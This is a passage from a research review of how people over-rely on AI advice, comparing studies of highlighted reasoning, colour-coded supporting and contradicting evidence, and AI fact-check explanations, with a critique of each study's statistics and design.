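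*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found an effect in the opposite direction. In the study, 52 people diagnosed a made-up disease from images of block-shaped creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 70 percent of cases. One group could earn a £4.50 bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening, while the other could earn £1.50 and read that it was mild. The high-stakes group took longer over each case but accepted more wrong advice. The study is small, and it changed the bonus and the description of the disease together, so the cause is unclear. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have deferred to the AI because they found it hard to confirm their own judgement. If so, pay can make people try harder, but the effort helps only when they have a good way to check the answer. People in the maze study could check it against a highlighted path, whereas Johnson's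 participants saw no explanation.

The effect of payment also depends on what it rewards. Holstein and colleagues tested three payment schemes with the same maximum payout on 180 people who classified distorted images. A bonus for solving any image without the AI led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. A bonus offered only on images where the AI's confidence was low reduced over-reliance and improved performance.

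### From mazes to text

The written directions in the maze studies are a poor model of a text rationale. "Left, left, up" describes a route and contains no argument, so it has little power to persuade. The directions left over-reliance about the same as with no explanation, whereas rationales in the praise study increased it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which used real written reasons, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent but did not help them override wrong advice. The effort of reading a rationale can't explain why it would make people more likely to follow the AI than no explanation would. Explaining that requires some account of persuasion or trust, which Vasconcelos et al. tried to keep out of their experiments.

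Errors are also harder to spot in highlighted text than in highlighted paths. A wrong path crosses a wall, which anyone can see by following it. Suppose an AI wrongly says that the document about Alder Bridge supports the claim that the bridge has stayed open since 2019, and highlights "opened to walkers in May 2019". The highlighted words are true and relevant, so they don't reveal the mistake. The reader has to find the unmarked sentence about the repairs, and the highlight may make them less likely to look. In a different experiment, on highlighted reasoning, people decided faster and missed errors.

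*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. Mazes are an exception, and so are some text tasks, such as finding a date that the document states outright.

Vasconcelos et al. tried a text task before using mazes. In two registered studies, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, which had one paragraph in the easy condition and five in the hard one. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage. They saw no large effect, so they stopped early, with far fewer participants than planned, and did not report the numbers. They suggest that five paragraphs were still too easy, since people could skim for keywords. In the hard condition without highlights, at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the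 other said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. Because the studies ended early, they can't show that highlights had no effect. But they are the closest test of the account on text by the people who proposed it, and the results did not support it.

A later study on text, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the reverse of the maze pattern. In it, 200 people chose someone's profession from five options after reading a short biography. About half saw only the AI's guess, and the rest also saw the words that had counted most for and against it. The highlights reduced agreement with wrong guesses when the biography was clear-cut, but this benefit disappeared as the biographies became more ambiguous (p = .039 for the interaction). The same trend in accuracy was not significant (p = .118).

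The two results are compatible because the studies involve different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes more work, but it has one right exit, which a patient person will find. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they judged a biography without AI. If a text could equally well describe a surgeon or another kind of physician, neither more effort nor knowing which words influenced the AI will show which answer is right. Making an explanation easier to check therefore helps only if the reader can recognise the right answer.

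The cost-benefit account is also hard to test on text because researchers usually infer its main quantity, the cost of checking, from the result. If an explanation fails to reduce over-reliance, one can always say that it didn't make checking easy enough. The account can also accommodate methods that make people work harder. For example, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations, designed to make people think more, reduced over-reliance in experiments that included a path puzzle and a text-correction task. Vasconcelos et al. fit such methods into their account by saying that the methods raise the cost of simply accepting the answer. That may be right, but to test it researchers would need to measure the costs separately from over-reliance. Study 5 began to do this by measuring how much people valued an explanation, but only for mazes.

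## Checking highlighted reasoning: faster decisions and missed errors

In the maze experiments, highlights helped people reject wrong answers. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues found the opposite in *HoT* (March 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), where students checked a model's written reasoning. With highlights, students decided about a quarter faster but accepted 45 percent of wrong answers, compared with 28 percent for students who saw plain text. Students who saw highlights also recognised right answers slightly more often, so the overall effect depends on how often the AI is right.

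### Tagging the facts

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, in effect a long text rationale. In highlighted chain of thought, the model first copies the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning and puts the same tags around the phrases that use those facts. A short program turns the tags into colours, so a reader can match a price in the reasoning with the same price in the question.

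The model learns the format from eight worked examples in its prompt. These come from fifteen that the researchers tagged by hand. They counted a phrase as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it. As in the praise study, the model writes the highlights itself, so they may not be faithful.

Asking a model for tags also changes its answers. Across five models from 2024, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points on arithmetic and 2.5 on logical reasoning. The user study kept this benefit out of the comparison by showing both groups the same responses.

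### The experiment

The researchers collected 120 tagged responses, half to maths word problems and half to questions about a short passage. In each half, 30 answers were right and 30 were wrong. They then made a plain copy of every response by deleting the tags.

The researchers randomly assigned 63 undergraduate and graduate students to see either highlighted or plain responses. Each student judged whether each of ten answers was right, with up to two minutes for each. Everyone saw a written rationale and only the highlights varied, so the study can't show how the rationale itself affected their judgement.

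| | Plain reasoning | Highlighted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct verdicts when the AI is right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct verdicts when the AI is wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Under-reliance therefore fell from 21 to 16 percent, while over-reliance rose from 28 to 45 percent. Students with highlights accepted both right and wrong answers more often. They may also have become worse at telling the two apart, since they accepted right answers only 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 51 points with plain reasoning.

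### Which differences could be chance

Nguyen and colleagues report no significance test for these results in the main text or in the appendices about the study. The spread in accuracy they give for right answers is 28.3 points with plain reasoning and 20.3 with highlights. For wrong answers, it is 22.0 points with plain reasoning and 30.1 with highlights.

The paper doesn't define the spread, but it can't be a standard error, because scores between 0 and 100 percent can't produce a standard error above about 9 points in a group of about 30 people. It is most likely the standard deviation of the students' individual scores. If so, and if the two groups were about the same size, the drop of 17.4 points on wrong answers has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 31 points (p is roughly .01), and the gain of 5.7 points on right answers has one from about −7 to 18.

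The extra missed errors are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvement on right answers and the narrowing of the gap from 51 to 39 points easily could be. The highlights may only have made students more willing to say yes. The time saved can't be checked in the same way because the results table doesn't give the spread of the times.

The time limit raises another doubt. According to an appendix, an answer that took more than two minutes counted as "incorrect". This could mean that the student got no credit, or that the system recorded the student as judging the AI's answer "incorrect". In the second case, a student who ran out of time would gain a point if the AI was wrong and lose one if it was right. Students with plain reasoning were slower and probably ran out of time more often, so this rule alone would push the results in the direction the researchers found.

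Running out of time probably can't explain the whole drop. If students with plain reasoning would otherwise have caught errors only as often as those with highlights, about 39 percent more of their wrong answers would have had to run out of time. That seems unlikely when the average was 62 seconds. Timeouts on a smaller share could still explain part of the drop.

### What the students missed

An appendix gives examples of wrong answers that students accepted when shown highlights. In one, a music festival costs 420, a youth club will pay a fifth of that, and the organiser already has 90. The model correctly calculates the club's share as 84 but doesn't subtract it, so it answers that the organiser still needs 330 instead of 246. The model had highlighted the correct facts, so a student who matched the colours would have found nothing wrong.

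In another example, a football passage describes three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter, but the model counts only two and doesn't highlight the third. Highlights that also marked contradictions might have drawn attention to it, but these marked only what the model had selected as important.

Highlights like these make it easy to check that the model copied its facts correctly. They do little to help students check the steps between the facts or notice facts that the model left out. A student could easily mistake checking the copied facts for checking the whole answer. This would fit the cost-benefit account from the maze studies, since the highlights reduced the effort needed for a check that didn't expose the error. The examples don't prove this, though, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and don't report how many students accepted the same answers without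 highlights.

### How often the AI has to be right

Nguyen and colleagues list better accuracy among the benefits of highlights for readers. In the study itself, where half of the answers were wrong, the averages point the other way. They argue that models are usually right far more often than that, and for this reason they report the two kinds of answer separately. Overall accuracy for any error rate follows from:

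overall accuracy = share of AI answers that are right × accuracy on right answers + share that are wrong × accuracy on wrong answers

Highlights raised accuracy by an average of 5.66 points when the AI was right and lowered it by an average of 17.38 points when the AI was wrong. The paper gives no break-even point, but these averages imply that highlights raise overall accuracy only when the AI is right on more than about 75 percent of answers (17.38 ÷ (17.38 + 5.66)).

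| AI answers that are right | Overall accuracy, plain | Overall accuracy, highlighted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | −5.9 points |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | −0.1 points |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | +3.4 points |

The 75 percent figure is very uncertain because it depends on the gain on right answers, which could be due to chance. If the true gain were 2 points, the AI would have to be right 90 percent of the time. If it were 12 points, 59 percent would be enough. If there were no gain, highlights would lower accuracy for any AI that makes mistakes.

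In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues apply the same formula to the accuracy of five models on 17 datasets. They estimate that highlights would raise the accuracy of people's verdicts by an average of 3.33 points. But they estimate that highlights would lower it for all five models on SpartQA, a set of questions about where objects are in relation to each other. The models were right less than 75 percent of the time on these questions.

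The average of 3.33 points also overstates how much highlights help readers. The researchers used each model's accuracy with tags for the highlighted version and its accuracy without tags for the plain version, so part of the gain comes from better answers. On AQUA, a set of algebra problems, tags raised one model's accuracy from about 81 to 96 percent, and the estimated benefit to readers is 5.8 points. That benefit would have been about 1.3 points if the model had been right 81 percent of the time in both versions. The combined figure may be reasonable for deciding whether to ask a model for tags at all, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether to show the tags as colours.

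### When errors are rare

Even when highlights raise average accuracy, they can do more harm than good. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 900 of them are right. At the rates in the study, readers would make these mistakes:

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 191 | 140 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 45 |
| All mistakes | 218 | 185 |

With highlights, people make 51 fewer needless rejections but accept 17 more errors. Accepting an error is often worse than rejecting a right answer, because the error can end up in a medical record or a court filing, while someone who rejects a right answer may only have to look it up again. In this example, highlights do more harm than good once an accepted error is about three times as harmful as a needless rejection. They would also save about four hours of reading over the 1,000 answers, or roughly 15 minutes for each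 extra error accepted.

These figures assume that people catch errors equally well when errors are rare, which is doubtful. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. Students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer, and missed 51 percent on average when only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous. If the same happens when people check AI reasoning, readers would miss more than 28 or 45 of the 100 wrong answers. The student experiments can't show whether highlights would then matter more or less.

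An AI that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be right much less often on the answers people check, because some systems send people only the cases in which the AI has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 such cases, and the AI was right on only 46 (38 percent). People who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. For an AI that is right 38 percent of the time, the rates from the highlighting study imply that highlights would lower accuracy by nearly 9 points.

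### Good and bad highlights

An earlier study suggests that how much time highlights save and how much harm they do both depend on their quality. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, asked paid online workers to sort documents. The three tasks were to decide whether a research abstract described a study of older adults, whether an abstract described a study of technology for online social contact, and whether an Amazon review was about a book. The workers saw no AI answer, so any effect came from the highlights alone.

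Two of the researchers graded each highlight for how much it would help someone decide. They then randomly assigned workers to conditions in which 0, 33, 66 or 100 percent of the documents had useful highlights. A fifth group saw no highlights, and a sixth saw merged highlights from several people. In total, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements.

Workers whose documents all had useful highlights were significantly faster than those with no highlights on two of the three tasks. For the Amazon reviews, the median time fell from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds. In a second experiment, which used long abstracts with mostly useful highlights, the median time fell by 44 percent in one version and 34 percent in the other. Median accuracy stayed the same. But in the version with the 44 percent drop, 41 percent of the workers who were offered highlights took the job, compared with 23 percent of those who weren't,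 so the two groups may have differed in commitment.

Good highlights did not significantly improve workers' accuracy on any task. The evidence that bad highlights can hurt accuracy varied across the three tasks, although Ramírez and colleagues call the effect consistent. On the Amazon reviews, workers who got useful highlights on only a third of the documents were less accurate than every other group, including the one without highlights. On the technology abstracts, the only significant difference was between workers whose highlights were always useful and those whose highlights never were. On the abstracts about older adults, no difference was significant.

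On the Amazon reviews, workers whose highlights were never useful were faster and more accurate than those whose highlights were useful a third of the time. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the first group learned to ignore the highlights. If so, highlights are most dangerous when they are useful often enough for readers to trust them somewhat. A reader checking an accurate AI would have few chances to learn that its highlights can mislead.

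One program in the study produced misleading highlights because it picked the passage that best answered the sorting question, even when the document held no answer. Only 18 to 62 percent of the highlights from these 2019 programs were useful, depending on the program and the task. Current models would probably do much better, but any system that must always highlight something has the same problem when a document holds no answer.

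### Saving time without missing errors

Faster checking doesn't always come with more missed errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or an explanation written by a language model.

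People worked faster with either the paragraphs or the explanation than with the full article. Those who saw the paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as those with the full article, but those who saw the explanation accepted more answers and missed more errors. The paragraphs gave readers the source's own words with some context, whereas the explanation came from a model told to justify the answer whether or not it was right, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. The result is therefore evidence against one-sided explanations, and a model told to look for mistakes might have helped.

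Highlights may work better in a different display. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the highlighting study, tested 125 students on checking maths solutions. One group read plain reasoning, while another group had coloured highlights, a summary of the key numbers, and buttons that revealed one step at a time. Students judged 73.5 percent of solutions correctly with plain reasoning and 80.6 percent with the new display (p = .047 after correction for several comparisons). They were also better at identifying the faulty step with the new display (79 percent versus 66 percent), so they weren't just more suspicious.

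The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain why their results seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit, and students were not significantly faster with the new display. Revealing one step at a time may have made students read the parts between the highlights, but the design can't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the colours or the summary. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90 percent, more than the average in any group. With only one right solution per student, the experiment provides little evidence on whether the display also makes people reject good answers. The statistics need checking because the paper reports exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, for finding the faulty step and for time.

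## Marking support and contradiction in different colours

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, readers with highlights missed more errors, and the highlights marked only the facts the model used. A designer could also mark the evidence against an answer. In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing supporting sentences in green and contradicting ones in red. With both colours, people left out 52 percent of the statements that conflicted with part of their source, compared with 23 percent with only green and 28 percent with no highlights. But the highlights were always correct, and the researchers had written nearly all of the benchmark's contradictions into the sources.

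Others had proposed similar displays. Ramírez and colleagues suggested in 2019 that when a document contains no evidence for something, a program should mark a passage that gives evidence against it, or mark nothing. Sun describes a broader proposal called evaluative AI, in which a system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one.

In 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot also had a button that searched the web and coloured the statements in an answer. Green meant that the search had found similar content. Orange covered two quite different results, finding different content and finding nothing relevant. By October 2026, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* described only links to sources.

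### The experiment

Participants read short answers to questions, each shown beside the documents it cited. They chose whether to include each sentence of an answer as it stood or leave it out, as if deciding what to cite. The 15 answers contained 35 sentences. For 15 sentences, the documents held only supporting evidence, so the right choice was to include them. For the other 20, the documents held both supporting and contradicting evidence. The right choice was to leave these out, because citing them as they stood would ignore the conflict.

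Participants could read the full documents in all three conditions. In the source-only condition, the documents had no highlights. In the green condition, clicking a sentence in the answer turned the supporting sentences in the documents green. In the green-and-red condition, the same click also turned the contradicting sentences red.

The highlights came from the benchmark's human annotations, although the paper is mainly about a model that finds such evidence automatically. If the model had chosen the highlights and the red marks had failed to help, the researchers could not have told whether the colours were useless or the model had marked the wrong sentences.

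The researchers recruited 31 fluent English speakers through Prolific and excluded one who failed the attention checks. The remaining 30 each worked under all three conditions. Someone who has already judged an answer can't judge it afresh with different highlights, so the researchers split the answers into three blocks of five and gave each person a different block in each condition. Each block appeared about equally often in each condition. Every participant judged all 35 sentences once, for a total of 1,050 decisions.

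The researchers counterbalanced the conditions with a Williams Latin square, which uses all six possible orders equally often, so each condition directly follows each of the others equally often. People could still learn in the green-and-red condition that the documents contain contradictions, and then look for them in the other two conditions. That would improve their results there, so the benefit of the red marks may be somewhat larger than measured.

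### One sentence in the three displays

One example from the benchmark, which was not among the 15 answers in the study, concerns the leukaemia drug CPX-351. According to the answer, the drug combines daunorubicin and cytarabine in a 1:5 ratio, and US and European regulators have approved it for adults with certain new cases of acute myeloid leukaemia. The source is 14 sentences long.

A reader who has only the source and looks for this statement will soon find the second sentence, which says the same thing in almost the same words. Only someone who reads to the end will learn that the last two sentences contradict it, giving the ratio as 5:1 and saying that the US approved the drug for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia instead.

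With only green highlights, clicking the statement lights up the second sentence. This seems to confirm the statement completely, and nothing draws attention to the end of the text. With green and red highlights, the last two sentences also light up, in red, and the reader can compare them with the second. By the study's rule, the reader should then leave the statement out.

The statement is in fact true. The researchers had added the last two sentences to contradict it.

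### What readers caught

| | Source only | Green | Green and red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included when there was no conflict (correct) | 73.0% | 77.6% | 85.8% |
| Left out when there was a conflict (correct) | 27.9% | 23.4% | 51.9% |
| Asymmetry score | 44.2 | 56.3 | 36.3 |
| Average time per answer | 114.2 seconds | 90.7 seconds | 116.9 seconds |

Before collecting data, Chu and colleagues registered four hypotheses and chose as their main test whether people would leave out more of the conflicted sentences with green and red than with green alone. People left out 28.5 percentage points more of them with both colours (p = .0003, or .0029 after correction for nine tests). Cohen's d was 0.82, meaning that the average gain was 0.82 times the standard deviation of individual gains; the researchers had predicted at least 0.8. A rough 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these figures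 runs from 15 to 41 points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Green and red also raised accuracy on conflicted sentences by 24.0 points compared with the source alone (d = 0.72, p = .001).

Chu and colleagues also report that adding red had a benefit of 26.1 to 30.4 points in each of the six orders. This is surprisingly consistent, because with about five people per order and so much variation between people, the raw averages would typically spread over about 40 points. The reported figures may be estimates from a statistical model.

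The asymmetry score is accuracy on sentences without a conflict minus accuracy on sentences with one, calculated for each answer and then averaged. A high score means people accept supported sentences but overlook conflicts. Adding red to green lowered the score significantly (p = .031 after correction). However, the score with both colours was not significantly lower than with the source alone (p = .412), and it stayed far above the near-zero value the researchers had predicted.

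The results are clearer as the share of sentences that people left out. With the source only, people left out 27.0 percent of the sentences without a conflict and 27.9 percent of those with one. With green highlights, the figures were 22.4 and 23.4 percent. In both conditions, a conflict made almost no difference. Since people left out sentences without a conflict about as often, the 27.9 percent doesn't show that they spotted about a quarter of the conflicts. With green and red highlights, they left out 14.2 percent of the sentences without a conflict and 51.9 percent of those with one.

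Irons and colleagues suggested that people may be more accurate on complicated checks when sent to the whole source than when shown a few passages. In this study everyone had the whole source, but without red marks it seems to have hardly helped them act on conflicts.

Green highlights saved people about 23 seconds per answer compared with the source alone (p = .018). Adding red highlights removed that saving, though the difference between the two highlighted conditions was just short of significant (p = .052). Chu and colleagues think the red highlights made people examine evidence they would otherwise have skipped. They also expect green and red highlights together to save time in long documents, where contradictions are harder to find, but they tested only short ones.

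### False completeness

Chu and colleagues suggest that green highlights alone produce a "false-completeness bias", in which a reader clicks a sentence, sees the supporting text highlighted, and assumes nothing else in the document matters. If so, people with green highlights should include more sentences than people with none, whether or not there is a conflict. This would raise their accuracy where there is no conflict and lower it where there is one.

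On average, people did 4.6 points better with green highlights than with no highlights on sentences without a conflict, and 4.5 points worse on sentences with one. Neither difference was significant (p = .340 and p = .135), nor was the difference in asymmetry scores (p = .090), so the study did not establish that green highlights make people miss more conflicts. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect on conflicted sentences runs from 15 points worse to 6 points better, which means the highlights could do real harm and are unlikely to help much.

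The study was also poorly suited to detecting this bias. Readers with no highlights already treated conflicted sentences like any others, so green highlights could hardly make readers less vigilant. Those without highlights may have made the same mistake by stopping once they found a supporting sentence. A better test would use documents in which people find perhaps half of the conflicts unaided. It would also need far more than 30 participants, because Chu and colleagues chose that number to detect only large effects.

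Highlights may work better when a statement has no support at all, because the reader clicks on it and sees nothing marked. In a trial described in an earlier version of the paper, four graduate students checked statements, half of which had no support in the text. With highlights from the researchers' system, they took an average of 116 seconds per text and made no mistakes. With whole passages as evidence, they took 446 seconds and got 91 percent right. Four people are too few to settle anything, and they were checking for missing support rather than contradiction. The contradicted statement about CPX-351 produces a reassuring green sentence, which a statement with no source would not.

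### Planted contradictions

The benchmark contains about 3,300 pairs of sentences that contradict each other, but only 94 occurred naturally. The researchers added the rest in new passages at the end of the source documents. People wrote the answers, although the study treats them as the output of an AI search system. Before the additions, 97 percent of the 1,736 sentences in the answers had only supporting evidence, and 48 had any contradicting evidence.

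The additions reversed this almost completely. Only 13 sentences in the finished benchmark have supporting evidence and no contradiction, yet the study used 15 such sentences. The researchers must have removed some of the added passages or used documents from before they added them.

A planted contradiction often turns a true statement into one that participants are supposed to reject. The study therefore measured whether people act on disagreement between sources, which is useful before citing something but is different from catching an AI's errors. It included no sentences in which the AI misreported its only source. In such a case, nothing would be marked green, so the red marks might work better without support to weigh against them, or people might notice the problem without any colours.

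Conflicts were far more common in the study (20 of 35 sentences) than in the original documents (fewer than 3 in 100). Suppose people checked 1,000 sentences, 28 of which had conflicts, and behaved as they did in the study. With the source only, they would leave out 8 of the 28 conflicted sentences and 262 of the 972 others. With green and red highlighting, they would leave out 15 conflicted sentences and 138 others. Most of the benefit would then come from rejecting fewer sentences needlessly, and the evidence for that is weaker (p = .024 before correction and .142 after). People might also become less alert to red marks if they rarely saw any.

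### When a model chooses the marks

Human annotations are a best case for this kind of display, which would normally depend on a model's annotations. The model built by Chu and colleagues found 88 percent of the contradicting pairs in the benchmark's test set, but only 18 of the 24 that occurred naturally. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found at most 7 of the 24, though newer models may do better.

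When a model misses a contradiction, the green-and-red display looks exactly like the green one. If people then behave as they did with green alone, a system that finds three quarters of the contradictions would lead them to leave out about 45 percent of the conflicted sentences, compared with 52 percent in the study:

0.75 × 51.9 + 0.25 × 23.4 = 44.8 percent

The real figure could be lower, because someone used to red warnings may take their absence to mean that the system checked and found nothing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem with credibility warnings on disputed content, known as the implied truth effect. When only some items carry a warning, people find the unmarked ones more credible, even after being told how the labelling works. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which tested a tool that highlights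 questionable reasoning in online texts, worried that people would assume the unhighlighted parts were fine. The researchers considered letting people read without highlights first, but noted that people can be hard to correct once they have formed a view.

False red marks are another risk. About 91 percent of the pairs the model marked as contradictions were correct, but almost every sentence in the benchmark had a contradiction. Where contradictions are rare, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the red marks, and readers might learn to ignore them.

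People also have to open the evidence before the colours can help. Participants in the study clicked each sentence as part of the task. Sun cites an experiment in which people opened at least one of an AI's sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

### Evidence or verdict

In the study, red appeared only when the right choice was to leave the sentence out. A participant could have scored 100 percent without reading the documents, by rejecting every sentence that produced red and including all the others. Participants might therefore have treated red as the system's verdict and relied little on the marked passages.

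Participants left out only about half of the conflicted sentences, whereas they would have left out nearly all of them if everyone had followed the colour. They also took longer with red than with green alone, which suggests that at least some of them were reading the marked passages. Still, the average could combine people who rejected a sentence as soon as they saw red with others who ignored it. The gains varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 35 points.

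Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the colour from that of pointing to the contradicting passage. Marking both kinds of evidence in yellow would test whether pointing alone produces the effect. Putting red on a passage that doesn't contradict the answer would test more directly whether people follow the colour blindly, because anyone who read the passage would see that the mark was wrong.

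People still included 48 percent of the conflicted sentences when the contradiction was marked in red. Some may have overlooked or not understood it, but others may have read both passages and decided that the green one was right. Someone who knew about CPX-351 would do that, and the study would count it as a mistake.

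## Fact-checking with evidence, reasoning and verdicts shown separately

The red marks in the study by Chu and colleagues may have worked as evidence or as a verdict, and comparisons of text rationales with highlights have a similar problem. A rationale usually gives a verdict and argues for it, whereas a highlight may only point to evidence. If people accept more wrong answers with rationales, the cause could be the argument rather than the text format. Several fact-checking studies help separate these effects. In one from Google DeepMind, people who saw an AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together did much worse on the items the AI got wrong, while people who saw only its evidence did not. A later study found no clear harm from adding an explanation when readers already had the AI's verdict and its source documents.

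### Format and content

In the Alder Bridge example, the rationale gives both the evidence that the council closed the bridge and the conclusion that it did not stay open, while the highlight gives only the evidence. To test format alone, researchers would have to compare the highlight with a written note that gives only the same fact. The praise study kept the verdict constant by showing the label in all four AI interfaces, but its rationales still contained arguments that its highlights lacked.

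The difference in content can be larger than this. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024), 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged eight news items with the help of a simulated AI. One group saw only a truthfulness score. Another also saw a readability grade and highlights on evidence and emotional language, and a third saw the score with a short free-text explanation. People had prepared all of these explanations. The free text could include facts that highlights on the article could not, such as a summary from the fact-checking website Snopes. If the free text worked better, these extra facts might be the reason.

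It is unclear whether free text worked better than highlights. Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73 to 82 percent once they saw the AI's output, averaged over the three versions (no explanation, highlights and free text), while journalists' accuracy stayed at almost 90 percent. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free text helped crowdworkers most, because journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with highlights (p = .02) but not with free text (p = .32). As Gelman warned, a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, and each version had only 8 to 10 journalists. Schmitt and colleagues also conclude that free text led to blind trust, but their main test of blind trust compares types of news item and groups of people, not the three versions. The ratings give clearer evidence that crowdworkers trusted the AI more with either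 kind of explanation than with none. Trust did not differ significantly between highlights and free text.

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted decision-making*, a master's thesis by Robbemond (2023), came closer to keeping the content constant. In it, 375 people each rated the credibility of four statements. Five groups got an AI system's assessment as text, audio, charts, charts with text, or charts with audio, and a control group had no AI help. Every format gave the same figures: the probability that the statement was true, the number of articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. Participants chose the right one of four credibility categories 34 percent of the time without help, 39 percent with charts, 47 percent with text, 50 percent with charts and text, 55 percent with charts and audio, and 56 percent with audio alone.

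Even here, the formats differed in content. The text and audio began with the system's verdict in words, such as "somewhat credible", while the charts gave only figures, which people had to convert into a category themselves. This may be why the charts did worst. The system's assessments were also always correct, so any format that made people agree with them would have raised accuracy. Robbemond acknowledges that the experiment can't show what happens when the AI is wrong.

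### Convincing wrong explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, did include wrong answers from the model. They gave 80 people claims that others had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, in one of five conditions with 16 people each. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model that got 78 percent of the claims right.

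| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was about the same with explanations (74 percent) as with passages (73 percent), and people took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, 65 percent of people's answers matched it. When people saw only the claim, 51 percent of their answers to these same claims were wrong, which is 14 points lower. This difference is labeled significant in a caption in the paper, but the published averages and standard deviations give a two-sided p of about .1. The evidence is stronger for the 19-point difference between explanations and passages,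 with p about .03 before any correction.

That gap doesn't show that written explanations are inherently worse than quoted evidence, because the two differed in other ways, any of which could have caused it. Si and colleagues point out that the explanations included the AI's verdict and the passages did not. The passages were also far longer, at nearly 1,900 words per claim, and made no argument. They sometimes lacked a sentence that people needed to check the claim, more often when the AI was wrong. This probably lowered accuracy with the passages too.

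The condition that showed both the explanation and the passages is more informative, because it adds the passages while keeping the verdict and argument. When the explanation was wrong, people were 43 percent accurate with both and 35 percent accurate with the explanation alone. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that showing both significantly reduced over-reliance, but their test gives p = .15. With 16 people per group, the passages could have helped a lot or not at all.

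Arguments for both sides significantly reduced over-reliance, but they also lowered people's accuracy by 14 points when the ordinary explanation was right, because the model could generate a convincing argument for a false answer. For one claim about a baseball manager who ranks fifth in career wins, it generated a false third-place ranking to support the claim.

### Taking the explanation apart

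Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed different groups of raters different parts of the same AI fact-check. The raters, Prolific workers with no special training, judged whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. They could search the web themselves. The sentences came from the chatbot's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers had established which ones were correct.

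The AI fact-checker, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, wrote its reasoning about each claim, and gave a judgment. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the most common judgment became its answer. Its confidence was a simple share:

confidence = runs that gave the most common judgment ÷ all runs with valid formatting

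The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences, and unassisted raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, so the researchers wanted to use people only where the AI was unsure. Their main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was at most 62 percent. The AI got 60.5 percent of these right and about 111 wrong.

About 72 people took part in each of ten conditions. One condition offered no assistance, and the other nine showed different parts of the AI's output. The table gives participants' accuracy on sentences that the AI got wrong. Percentages marked "about" are approximate because they were converted from log-odds.

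| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Change in log-odds from no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 61.5% | |
| Search results and evidence | 64.0% | Not significant |
| Evidence and reasoning, no judgment | about 53–57% | −0.17 to −0.34, not significant |
| Judgment alone | about 53–57% | −0.17 to −0.34, not significant |
| Judgment and confidence | about 53% | −0.356 (p = .042) |
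| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | about 46% | −0.636 (p < .001) |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | about 43% | −0.768 (p < .001) |

When raters saw the evidence, reasoning and judgment together, their odds of rating a sentence correctly were less than half those of unassisted raters on the same sentences. This baseline accounts for the mistakes that people would have made anyway. The result remains significant after correction for the number of conditions.

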